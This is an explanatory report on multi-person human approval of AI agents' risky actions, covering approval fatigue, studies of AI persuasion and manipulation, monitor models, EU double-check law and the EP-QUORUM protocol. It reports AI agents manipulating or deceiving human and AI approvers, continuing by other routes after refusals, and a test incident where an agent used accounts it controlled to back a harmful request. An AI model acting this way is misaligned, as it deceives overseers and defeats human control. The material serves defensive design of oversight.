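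This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Anthropic published the results to support its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

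The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, while the volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved 55% of the unsafe requests with the simplest prompt. The tasks and the people differed, but the circumstances probably mattered too. The volunteers only reviewed requests, half of which were unsafe. The testers met one dangerous command in the middle of other work, which is closer to how developers use an agent.

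Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need more changes for reasons unrelated to safety, but they also give people a whole task to judge.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the first signs of fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting can stop a long task from going wrong, but it would have come too late to save PocketOS's database, which disappeared in nine seconds.

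### What practitioners say about fatigue

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The answers are self-reported, so the real rates of carelessness may be higher.

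One interviewee read every request and found it exhausting. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, said they would read nothing and just test the result. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so software should not treat them as a lasting preference. This is a good reason to be wary of standing rules. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had told it to stop asking about certain shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts.

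People do try to save their attention for dangerous actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But developers who check an agent's code carefully do not always review its actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% did so.

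Developers who knew about the risks did not approve requests more carefully either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Warning approvers about past incidents may therefore do little to make them more careful.

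Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This fits the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where people refused more unsafe requests when they could see the details and history.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' use of files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, but not what it would do to the files.

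Reducing the number of prompts would leave people more time for the important ones. Anthropic reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network, cut permission prompts by 84%. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, the automated reviewer left only three for a person. With so few requests, a company could show several approvers a full history for each. However, Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer can be misled and was not designed to stop a model that hides its intentions.

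Even a careful refusal may not stop an agent from pursuing the same result by other means. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several of its requests were refused, Codex stopped asking and continued in another way. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If a quorum refuses to let an agent delete a live database, the software should also block other ways to get the same result, such as emptying the tables one at a time.

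## Whether an AI system can manipulate its approvers

People approve many unsafe requests even when the prompt contains no argument for them. An AI agent can also argue for its request, answer an approver's doubts and ask again after a refusal. Experiments from 2026 show that AI models can change what people believe and some of what they do. These experiments all tested people one at a time, usually with little at stake, so they are better evidence about a single approver than about a quorum.

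### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives a person evidence to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses the person's reasoning, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias.

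Each participant gave an initial view on a public policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of health supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The model had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques with about half of these people, and not to deceive or make things up with the others. Participants then gave their view again and chose whether to act on it.

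An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's messages when the model was told to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour on policy.

People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, although the model may have used these appeals more when someone was already resisting. A company that scans its agent's messages for pressure tactics would learn something about the agent, but not how likely its approvers are to give in.

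The effects also depended on the subject. The table shows where talking to the model had a significantly different effect from reading the cards:

| Subject | Strengthened a belief | Reversed a belief | Led to a free action, such as signing a petition | Led people to commit their own bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More often, both versions | More often, both versions | More often, both versions | No clear effect |
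| Finance | More often, both versions | More often, both versions | No clear effect | More often, both versions |
| Health | Less often, without instructions to manipulate | More often, only with instructions to manipulate | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The model changed behaviour on two of the six measures. Its results on health may have been weak partly because it was compared with health cards that looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. With this much variation, a company can't assume that a model that did poorly at selling supplements would also do poorly at arguing for a database deletion.

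### AI against skilled human persuaders

AI models have also out-argued people with years of practice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations, in most of which a person or an AI model tried to change someone's mind. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

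On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write messages of about 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, although the debaters had also received extra coaching by then. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as the debaters, so the limit only reduced its influence.

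A company can easily apply a similar limit by letting the agent submit one short justification with each request and not letting it chat with approvers. The approvers would lose some useful explanation, but the company can give them the important facts from independent evidence.

Approvers would also have fewer claims to check. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. At two minutes each, 37 claims would take more than an hour to check. People could not rely on instinct instead, because their sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. The company could require the agent to list the few facts its request depends on. For the database deletion, the agent might list that a working backup exists and that no other program still uses the old copy. Someone could then check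 both without asking the agent.

Fact-checking will not catch everything, because a persuasive argument can consist almost entirely of true statements. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a separate 2026 experiment, 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed the researchers' accuracy test. An agent could likewise give three true reasons for a deletion and omit that the backup is a month old.

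*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. This appears more useful than labelling a message as AI-generated, which has not been found to reduce the message's effect, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. But an approver already knows that the agent is asking for approval, and could soon start to ignore a notice that appears on every request. Showing approvers what the agent gains from approval, such as finishing its task sooner or getting wider access, may work better.

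Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect a quorum, because an approval only has to last until the action runs. The follow-up came too late to show whether a timelock of a day or two would give approvers time to change their minds.

### From changed opinions to approvals

An approver's decision may not match their opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in opinion with changes in behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, a conversation with an AI model lasting about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Signing required a name and an email address.

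The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the smallest increase in signatures.

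With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, so opinion and action may still be related. The correlation is also across types of conversation rather than individuals, so it does not show that people signed petitions they disagreed with.

Attitude change shows that a model can influence people, but it is a poor predictor of approvals. A 13-point shift on an opinion scale can't be converted into a number of extra approvals. Similarly, a safeguard that reduces a model's effect on opinions, such as the limit on length and speed, might not reduce approvals by as much.

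The petition experiments also suggest that approvers who already trust an agent may be most at risk. Signatures rose mainly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who did not. An approver who has come to trust an agent, as Drift's contributors came to trust the trading firm, may not need convincing, and a small push to act now could be enough.

The result was similar when people in the comparison with human persuaders could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

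Approving a request takes little effort, as does signing a petition, but an approver has a duty to refuse harmful requests, may have to answer for a mistake and often knows the system well. These differences should make approvers harder to persuade than petition signers, but approvers are also prone to approval fatigue.

### When the agent is compromised

A compromised agent may not need to argue, because its user already relies on it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each person did three ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or booking travel, and saw one of three kinds of warning.

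With a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything questionable, even counting those who were unsure. A reminder beside every response raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work and required a response raised it to 25.0%. These may be rates per task, since the paper also counts 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, as having noticed an attack, which is higher than all three rates. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the small difference between the reminder and the alert is also uncertain.

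People who had, or thought they might have had, problems with AI before noticed 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the others. Confidence made no difference. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other users with each type of warning. Li and colleagues suggest that these professionals judged the quality of the agent's work without questioning how it had produced it. A company's most senior engineer may therefore not be its safest approver.

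Practice may be better preparation. More than 90% of the people who noticed a deception after a reminder or an alert said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues propose training people with simulated deceptions. However, they measured only people's intentions and did not test whether participants caught more deceptions the next time.

The alert worked best when people could easily check the agent's output. In a web search task, it raised the rate of noticing from 9.8% to 50%. In the travel task, where checking took more effort, the rate rose only from 7.9% to 15%. A warning to an approver should therefore come with a quick way to check, such as a link to the backup service's own record. The software can show an alert only if it detects something suspicious.

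Warnings can backfire. Some people who saw reminders or alerts but missed the deception trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

If one suspicious approver can stop a request, a quorum can catch manipulation that individual approvers usually miss. Suppose each of three approvers has a 25% chance of noticing the manipulation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices is 58%. Under a 2-of-3 rule, however, the request fails only if at least two refuse, which happens 16% of the time.

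### A second model as adviser

An approver could also get help from another AI model. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 people. Each person made four decisions while talking to an AI model: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business plan to present and how much file access to give a coding agent. In two of the conversations, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting access to far more files than the job needed.

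Some participants also had a warden, a second model that read the conversation and sent them private advice when it detected manipulation. The warden could not block anything, and the person still made the decision. The manipulative model succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden was the weaker model.

The warden reduced the manipulative model's success by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the tasks, but by only 19 points in hiring, where the result was not statistically significant. It also raised false alarms about honest models, sometimes flagging a fair discussion of two candidates as an attempt to steer the choice. As a result, people made the right decision with an honest model 8.6 percentage points less often. Some of this caution was reasonable, since people who held back in the file-access task usually offered narrower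 access instead of refusing outright.

The study also included 16,212 simulated conversations in which an AI model took the person's place. In the simulations that compared wardens of different strength, the manipulative model succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with a strong one. The weak warden's result is encouraging for companies whose adviser is less capable than their agent. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so the simulations probably overstate the benefit. The simulations also suggest that a warden should explain its concern, because a risk warning without an explanation worked much less well.

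The experiment did not test the warden against an agent that tries to defeat it. The instructions that Wachowiak and colleagues published for the manipulative model do not mention the warden. A model that knew about the warden could adapt its argument to avoid setting it off.

The results with real people show why a quorum needs help resisting manipulation. Suppose three approvers talk to the manipulative model separately and give in independently. If each gives in 65.4% of the time, a 2-of-3 quorum passes the harmful request 72% of the time, which is worse than a single approver. If each gives in 30.4% of the time, the quorum passes it 22% of the time. Requiring all three approvals lowers these figures to 28% and 3%. The benefit of requiring all three would be smaller if one argument convinced several approvers.

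A warden has to read the agent's arguments to monitor them, so they could manipulate it too. A reviewer like Claude Code's, which never sees those arguments, could work alongside the warden and check the agent's proposed actions. If every approver used the same warden, it would be another source of error shared by all of them.

### Should an AI reviewer have a vote?

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that AI agents instructed to influence an AI reviewer raised its approval rate by about 31 percentage points through deception, 19 through persuasion and 6 through coercion. An AI reviewer's approval should therefore not count towards a human quorum. If an AI reviewer held one of the three seats under a 2-of-3 rule, an agent that won it over would need to convince only one person.

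The company can let an automated reviewer hold requests but not approve them. An agent that fools the reviewer then removes one obstacle but still needs every human approval. The company would have to let people overrule false alarms, preferably with a written reason.

Part of the increase arose because agents instructed to influence the reviewer could continue after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. A refusal should therefore close the request until a person reopens it. Otherwise the agent can keep trying until the reviewer, human or AI, makes a mistake.

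### Only enrolled approvers count

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent under test asked a person to approve harmful code and used online accounts it controlled to support the request. The person refused. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, warned that some of the safety margins in its tests were narrow and depended on human vigilance.

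A quorum can depend less on vigilance if it counts only approvers whom the organisation enrolled before the agent made its request. This rule stops anyone from adding a friendly approver while a request is pending. If any account can approve, raising the threshold achieves little, because an agent that can open one account may be able to open ten. The organisation should confirm who each approver is, give each person one login and keep the list of approvers where the agent can't change it.

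Enrolling approvers stops fake accounts from voting, but it doesn't stop them from voicing support for a request. An enrolled approver who sees several strangers praising a request may take them for independent experts. The approval screen should leave out comments from accounts the organisation has not verified, or at least mark them clearly, and should not display a tally of outside support. If the agent reports that the database team has agreed to a deletion, the approver should ask the team directly, using contact details from the company's directory instead of a link in the request.

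## Two people checking one machine: EU law and studies of double checking

From December 2027, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require a quorum of at least two people to check a match from certain face-recognition and similar systems before an organisation may act on it. Experiments and hospital studies suggest that a second check can add much less than such a rule implies.

### What Article 14(5) requires

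The rule covers remote biometric identification, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The European Commission gives the example of a system that searches indexed internet pictures for a face taken from CCTV footage. A camera that checks for banned fans at a stadium entrance is outside the definition because people have to step in front of it to get in. The text published by the Future of Life Institute also excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, for example to unlock a phone.

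Under the article, as reproduced by the compliance company Blue Note Logic, the organisation using the system may not act or make a decision based on a match unless the match "has been separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". A natural person is a human being, so a second AI model cannot supply one of the confirmations. Both people need the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority presumably includes the power to reject a match, since someone who can only agree adds no protection.

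The rule restricts what an organisation does with a match. A system may still search for and flag a face, but guards may not stop the person based on the match until two people have confirmed it.

With two checkers this is a 2-of-2 rule, and either can block the action. But the article counts only confirmations and attaches no consequence to a refusal. Read literally, it would let an organisation ask a third person after one of the first two rejected the match. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms a false match with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that two checkers both confirm it is then 0.01. If the organisation can ask a third person when one of them refuses, the probability of getting two confirmations rises to 0.028.

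A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction adds that one of the two people may be the system's operator. It also suggests that automatically recording the separate checks in the system's logs could be sufficient. Such a record would show who confirmed the match but not how they decided.

The requirement applies in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

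The obligation was due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law moved the date for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new date applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision as one reason for the changes.

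### Pairs who monitored an automated system

A research group in Berlin has tested whether two people monitor a machine better than one. For *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses by opening two readings for each. The system made 144 diagnoses, all correct.

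Some participants worked alone. The others learned that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count. A partition separated the partners, and they were told not to talk.

People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked, pairs averaged 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

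If both partners had kept checking at the solo rate of 78%, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, each pair would have covered about 137. Working with a partner therefore reduced by about half the 25 extra checks the pair should have gained. The experiment was too small to establish whether the remaining gain was real. Most of that gain came early in the session, which is discouraging for approvers who will work together for months.

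*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments in which the system sometimes failed. People who had a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. People who had a partner but expected feedback on their individual performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than individuals.

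The group later studied people who check one after the other, as approvers often do. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people inspected the quality of chemical products in turn. When the first person's work was almost free of errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people inspecting alone.

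In the 2023 experiment, the first inspector was supposedly a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects, and some of them saw marks where the robot had found defects. The marks showed every defect in the first 240 images, but the robot then missed five. Students who had seen the marks found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked without them. Both groups uncovered nearly all of each image and took about the same time.

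That difference is modest evidence, because it would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. If the difference is real, people can look at the right place for long enough and still not see what is wrong. A company would not detect this by recording how long approvers spend on each request or whether they scroll to the end.

Someone who approves an AI agent's request is often in the same position, because the agent has usually reported that it already checked its own work.

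### Double checks in a children's hospital

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. They recorded whether each check was independent or "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other. To find errors, a reviewer compared each dose with the patient's records without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

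The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses nearly always double-checked when the rule required it, but they almost never did so independently. Where the rule applied, double checking had no statistically significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study does not rule out a useful benefit. It included only 36 independent checks, so it provides very little evidence about how well independent checking works.

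The other 1,577 doses did not require a second check, but nurses chose to get one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses, and the potential severity of errors was lower too. Nurses may have asked for a check when they had a specific doubt, which would give the second nurse something to look for. But because the nurses decided when to ask, the result does not prove that the optional checks prevented errors. Nurses who asked may have been more careful in general, or they may have chosen different kinds of doses to check.

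Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checking and 2.98 with single checking. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checking lowers error rates. Most comparisons in that review had not established whether nurses checked independently.

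### Why the second check weakens

One cause is shared responsibility. People put in less effort when a group will get the credit or blame, which psychologists call social loafing. Keeping the checkers apart does not prevent it. The partners in the 2016 experiment could not see each other's answers and still checked less, although expecting individual feedback did help.

Adding reviewers can make checking less reliable. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though a single case cannot show this.

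Deference to the first checker is different because the second checker may feel fully responsible and still consider the first reliable. The better the first checker's record, the less necessary it seems to repeat the work. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes a related effect in which people in an unclear situation see that nobody else looks worried and conclude that nothing is wrong. An approval screen with two green ticks and one empty box could have the same effect on the last approver.

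Knowing the first answer can also mislead someone who checks carefully. A nurse who hears "five millilitres" and then looks at the syringe may confirm that it holds five millilitres without asking whether five is the right dose. If the nurse calculated the dose from the prescription instead, they might get a different number.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses or doctors made before the double check and that still reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but did not notice the error.

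### Can more guards reduce security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire in three ways. Guards might do less because they expect colleagues to act. Managers might take more risks because the site seems safer. And each new guard is another person who might help an attacker.

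Extra engines on an aircraft reduce the chance that all of them stop, but increase the chance that one catches fire and destroys the plane. Similarly, extra guards can add risk because guards sometimes turn on their employers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

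Sagan illustrated the loss of effort with a simple model. A single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. If each addition instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level, a larger force does much better. The chance that at least one guard succeeds is then:

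| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all three assumptions, which differ mainly on the fourth and fifth guards. Bunn notes that no public data show how strong the effect is. In the 2016 Berlin experiment, having a partner reduced a person's full checks by about 25%. If a second guard caused the same loss, the pair would be 81% effective, only slightly better than one guard.

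The calculation assumes that any one guard can stop the attack, as any approver can when every approval is required. Reduced effort does more damage under a 2-of-3 rule, where one careful approver cannot block a request alone.

Bunn also argues that a larger force can deal better with a disloyal guard, because it has enough people to ensure that nobody is alone where one person could cause a catastrophe. This two-person rule is routine for people who handle nuclear weapons, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

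### What the nuclear rule adds

The nuclear rule requires much more than two people being present. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) describes how the US Air Force marks areas around nuclear weapons as "no-lone zones". Everyone who works there must have passed a reliability programme, completed safety training and been assigned to the task. They must also know the task well enough to quickly detect an incorrect or unlawful act. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that team members switch with each other to reduce complacency.

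Some weapons also had locks with split codes, so that one person set half the code and another set the rest. This prevents one person from doing both jobs, but it doesn't make either of them consider whether the action is right.

The two-person rule has a strong reputation, but Pedersen describes practices without comparing error or theft rates with and without it. Vetting, locks and armed guards also protect the weapons, so it is hard to tell how much the second person contributes. The work is also easier to supervise than an AI agent's. A technician who knows the procedure can see a colleague reach for the wrong part, but two people reviewing a face match or a deletion request may have no procedure that would reveal a mistake.

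The rule also doesn't protect against someone who can influence both people. In 1983, robbers at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow threatened the two guards who held the vault's keys and combinations, and took gold worth £26 million. An employee had told them which guards to threaten. The robbery, like the Drift theft, is a reason to hide the approvers' identities from an AI agent.

### What "separately verified" should mean

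The second check counts only if each person reaches an answer from the evidence before learning the other's. In remote biometric identification, the system has already proposed a match, so two checkers who never speak can still both start from it. An organisation could give each checker the original image and several similar faces, without marking which one the system chose. Picking a different face, or none, would count as rejecting the match.

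Similarly, when an agent asks to delete a database, each approver could independently look up which database the command would delete and when someone last restored its backup, then record both facts before deciding. The screen would hide the other approvals until everyone had answered. But hiding them can withhold a useful warning, and EP-QUORUM, a proposed protocol, advises showing earlier approvals to later approvers.

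Each checker also needs to know that someone will examine their own decisions. The organisation can add false matches or harmful requests to the queue, make sure they cannot take effect, and privately tell each checker how many they caught.

These planted cases would also show whether the two checks are independent. Suppose each person wrongly approves 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, both should approve the same harmful case about 1% of the time, or five times in 500. Some excess is normal, because a harmful case that closely resembles a safe one can fool anyone. But if both approve the same 40 of the 500, the second person has reduced the error rate only from 10% to 8%.

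## EP-QUORUM: a proposed protocol for multi-person approval of agent actions

When several people approve an agent's request, a program has to decide whether their approvals are enough. EP-QUORUM, proposed by Schrock (2026) in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, defines the checks those approvals must pass. Several of the checks address failures that cryptocurrency bridges and exchanges have suffered.

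EP-QUORUM is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its only author is Iman Schrock of the company EMILIA Protocol, and the IETF has neither adopted nor endorsed it. Revision 04, dated 6 September 2026, expires on 10 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

EP-QUORUM builds on another draft, *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), which deals mainly with how one person approves one action. That draft recommends that each approver sign with a key stored on their own device, which they unlock with a PIN or a biometric such as a fingerprint. A quorum consists of several such signatures.

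### What the policy settles in advance

An organisation writes a policy for each kind of risky action. Schrock's example names three officials:

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Whether people must approve in a set order | Ordered |
| Number required | How many approvals the action needs | 3 |
| Roster | Who may approve, and in which role | Rivera (program officer), Chen (authorising official), Okafor (inspector general) |
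| Distinct humans | Whether each place needs a different person | Yes |
| Window | The longest time allowed between the first approval and any later one | 900 seconds |

Under threshold mode, the alternative to ordered mode, any k of the n people on the roster can approve in any order. This is the ordinary k-of-n rule. Ordered mode is stricter even when it requires fewer approvals than there are people on the roster. If this policy required only two approvals, they would have to come from Rivera and then Chen, and Okafor could not replace either.

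The window limits how long an attacker with one approval has to get the others. At Drift, the attackers used signatures up to five days old. A 15-minute window would have forced them to deceive both council members at nearly the same time.

The default window is fifteen minutes, which is too short for some reviews. An approver who wants to restore part of a backup before agreeing to a deletion may need an hour. A company can set a longer window, and probably should for any request that people need to investigate.

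### One request, check by check

Suppose an AI agent at a government agency asks to delete an old database of grant payments. The software records the request in a fixed format, with the action, the target, the agent's identity and the policy that applies. It then computes a hash of the record, so any edit to the record would change the hash.

Each official signs a form that contains this hash, the version of the policy and an expiry time. Rivera's form carries the time 10:00, Chen's 10:04 and Okafor's 10:09. The program then goes through the checks:

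1. The policy makes sense. It has a recognised mode, a roster with people on it and a required number of at least one. A requirement of zero, which let anyone withdraw from Ronin's bridge in 2024, fails here.
2. Every signature is valid. One bad signature fails the whole set, even if enough good ones remain.
3. Every signature covers the same exact action.
4. Every signer is on the roster in the role they signed for. A valid signature from another senior official doesn't count.
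5. The signers are different people, and none of them made the request.
6. The signers used different keys.
7. There are enough approvals, in this case three.
8. The approvals follow the roster's order, and their times increase.
9. No approval is more than 15 minutes later than the first. Okafor's is nine minutes later.

The request passes. An optional tenth check gives stronger evidence of the order, but the example policy does not use it.

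Now suppose Okafor is on leave, and a colleague has also registered Chen's phone under Okafor's name. Chen signs twice, once under each name. The program receives three valid signatures with the right names and roles, but it rejects them because two came from the same key.

If Chen had a second phone registered under Okafor's name, the set would pass. The program can compare names and keys but not detect who is holding a phone, so the organisation has to establish that when it registers each device.

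In another case, Rivera and Chen approve deleting the old database, and the agent then changes the target to the live one. Okafor signs the new request. All three signatures are valid, but Okafor's covers a different hash, so the program rejects the set. Rivera and Chen would have to approve the new request.

Action binding works well here because the request changed after two people had approved it. It would not have helped if the agent had named the live database from the start and persuaded everyone that it was the old one.

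### Why the executing system repeats the checks

The service that collects approvals checks each one as it arrives, so it can reject a bad signature before it invalidates the whole set. The system that will carry out the action, in this case the database server, then repeats all the checks itself. Otherwise, a faulty or compromised approval service could pass off an incomplete set as complete.

The server also uses its own clock to check that the forms have not expired, since whoever prepares a form can write a false time on it. It then marks the approval as used, so that nobody can submit it again to the same system.

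Schrock requires the server to get the policy from a trusted source, separate from the approvals. If the server accepted a policy sent with the approvals, an attacker could send one genuine signature and a policy that required only one. Each signature also covers a particular version of the policy, so approvals collected under an older, looser version do not count under the current one.

The list of approvers' keys needs similar protection. A company that runs the approval service cannot forge Chen's signature, but if it controls the list, it can register its own key under Chen's name. Schrock therefore wants the organisation itself to hold the key that authenticates the list. If the organisation delegates this job, an administrator or a group of existing approvers must endorse every new entry. Approvals that rest on a list signed only by the service's operator should count as no more than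 the operator's claim that people approved, although the reference software does not yet apply this rule.

All of this protects the database only if the server refuses to act without a valid quorum. Some organisations will instead put the checks in a separate layer between the agent and the server. Such a layer can stop a mistaken or compromised agent, but anyone who controls the layer's code can bypass it. In the weakest arrangement, the agent acts freely and the software only keeps records. Schrock requires products to declare which arrangement they use.

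EP-QUORUM treats any ambiguity as a refusal. The action does not run if an approval is missing, a record is unreadable, the policy contains an unknown setting, or the server cannot get information it needs, such as a current list of cancelled keys. By contrast, Kelp's verifier signed anyway when it lost a source of records.

An outage at the approval service can therefore block an urgent repair unless the organisation has a separate plan for emergencies.

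### What a refusal does

An approver who refuses signs the refusal, just as they would an approval, so there is lasting evidence of who objected. A refused authorisation can never later be approved. This rule is stronger than Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, which attaches no consequence to a refusal.

The effect of a single refusal in threshold mode is less clear. Suppose the rule is 2-of-3, Rivera and Chen approve, and Okafor refuses. None of the listed checks covers refusals, and Schrock describes one person's dissent as adverse evidence that the executing system can weigh, so the two approvals might be enough for the action to proceed. Okafor may be the only one who noticed that the agent was misleading them, so for grave actions the organisation should configure the server to stop the action whenever anyone refuses.

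A refusal also ends only one attempt. Each new attempt gets a new identifier, so the organisation would still need its own rule that only a person can reopen a refused request.

### The flaw in the ordered approvals

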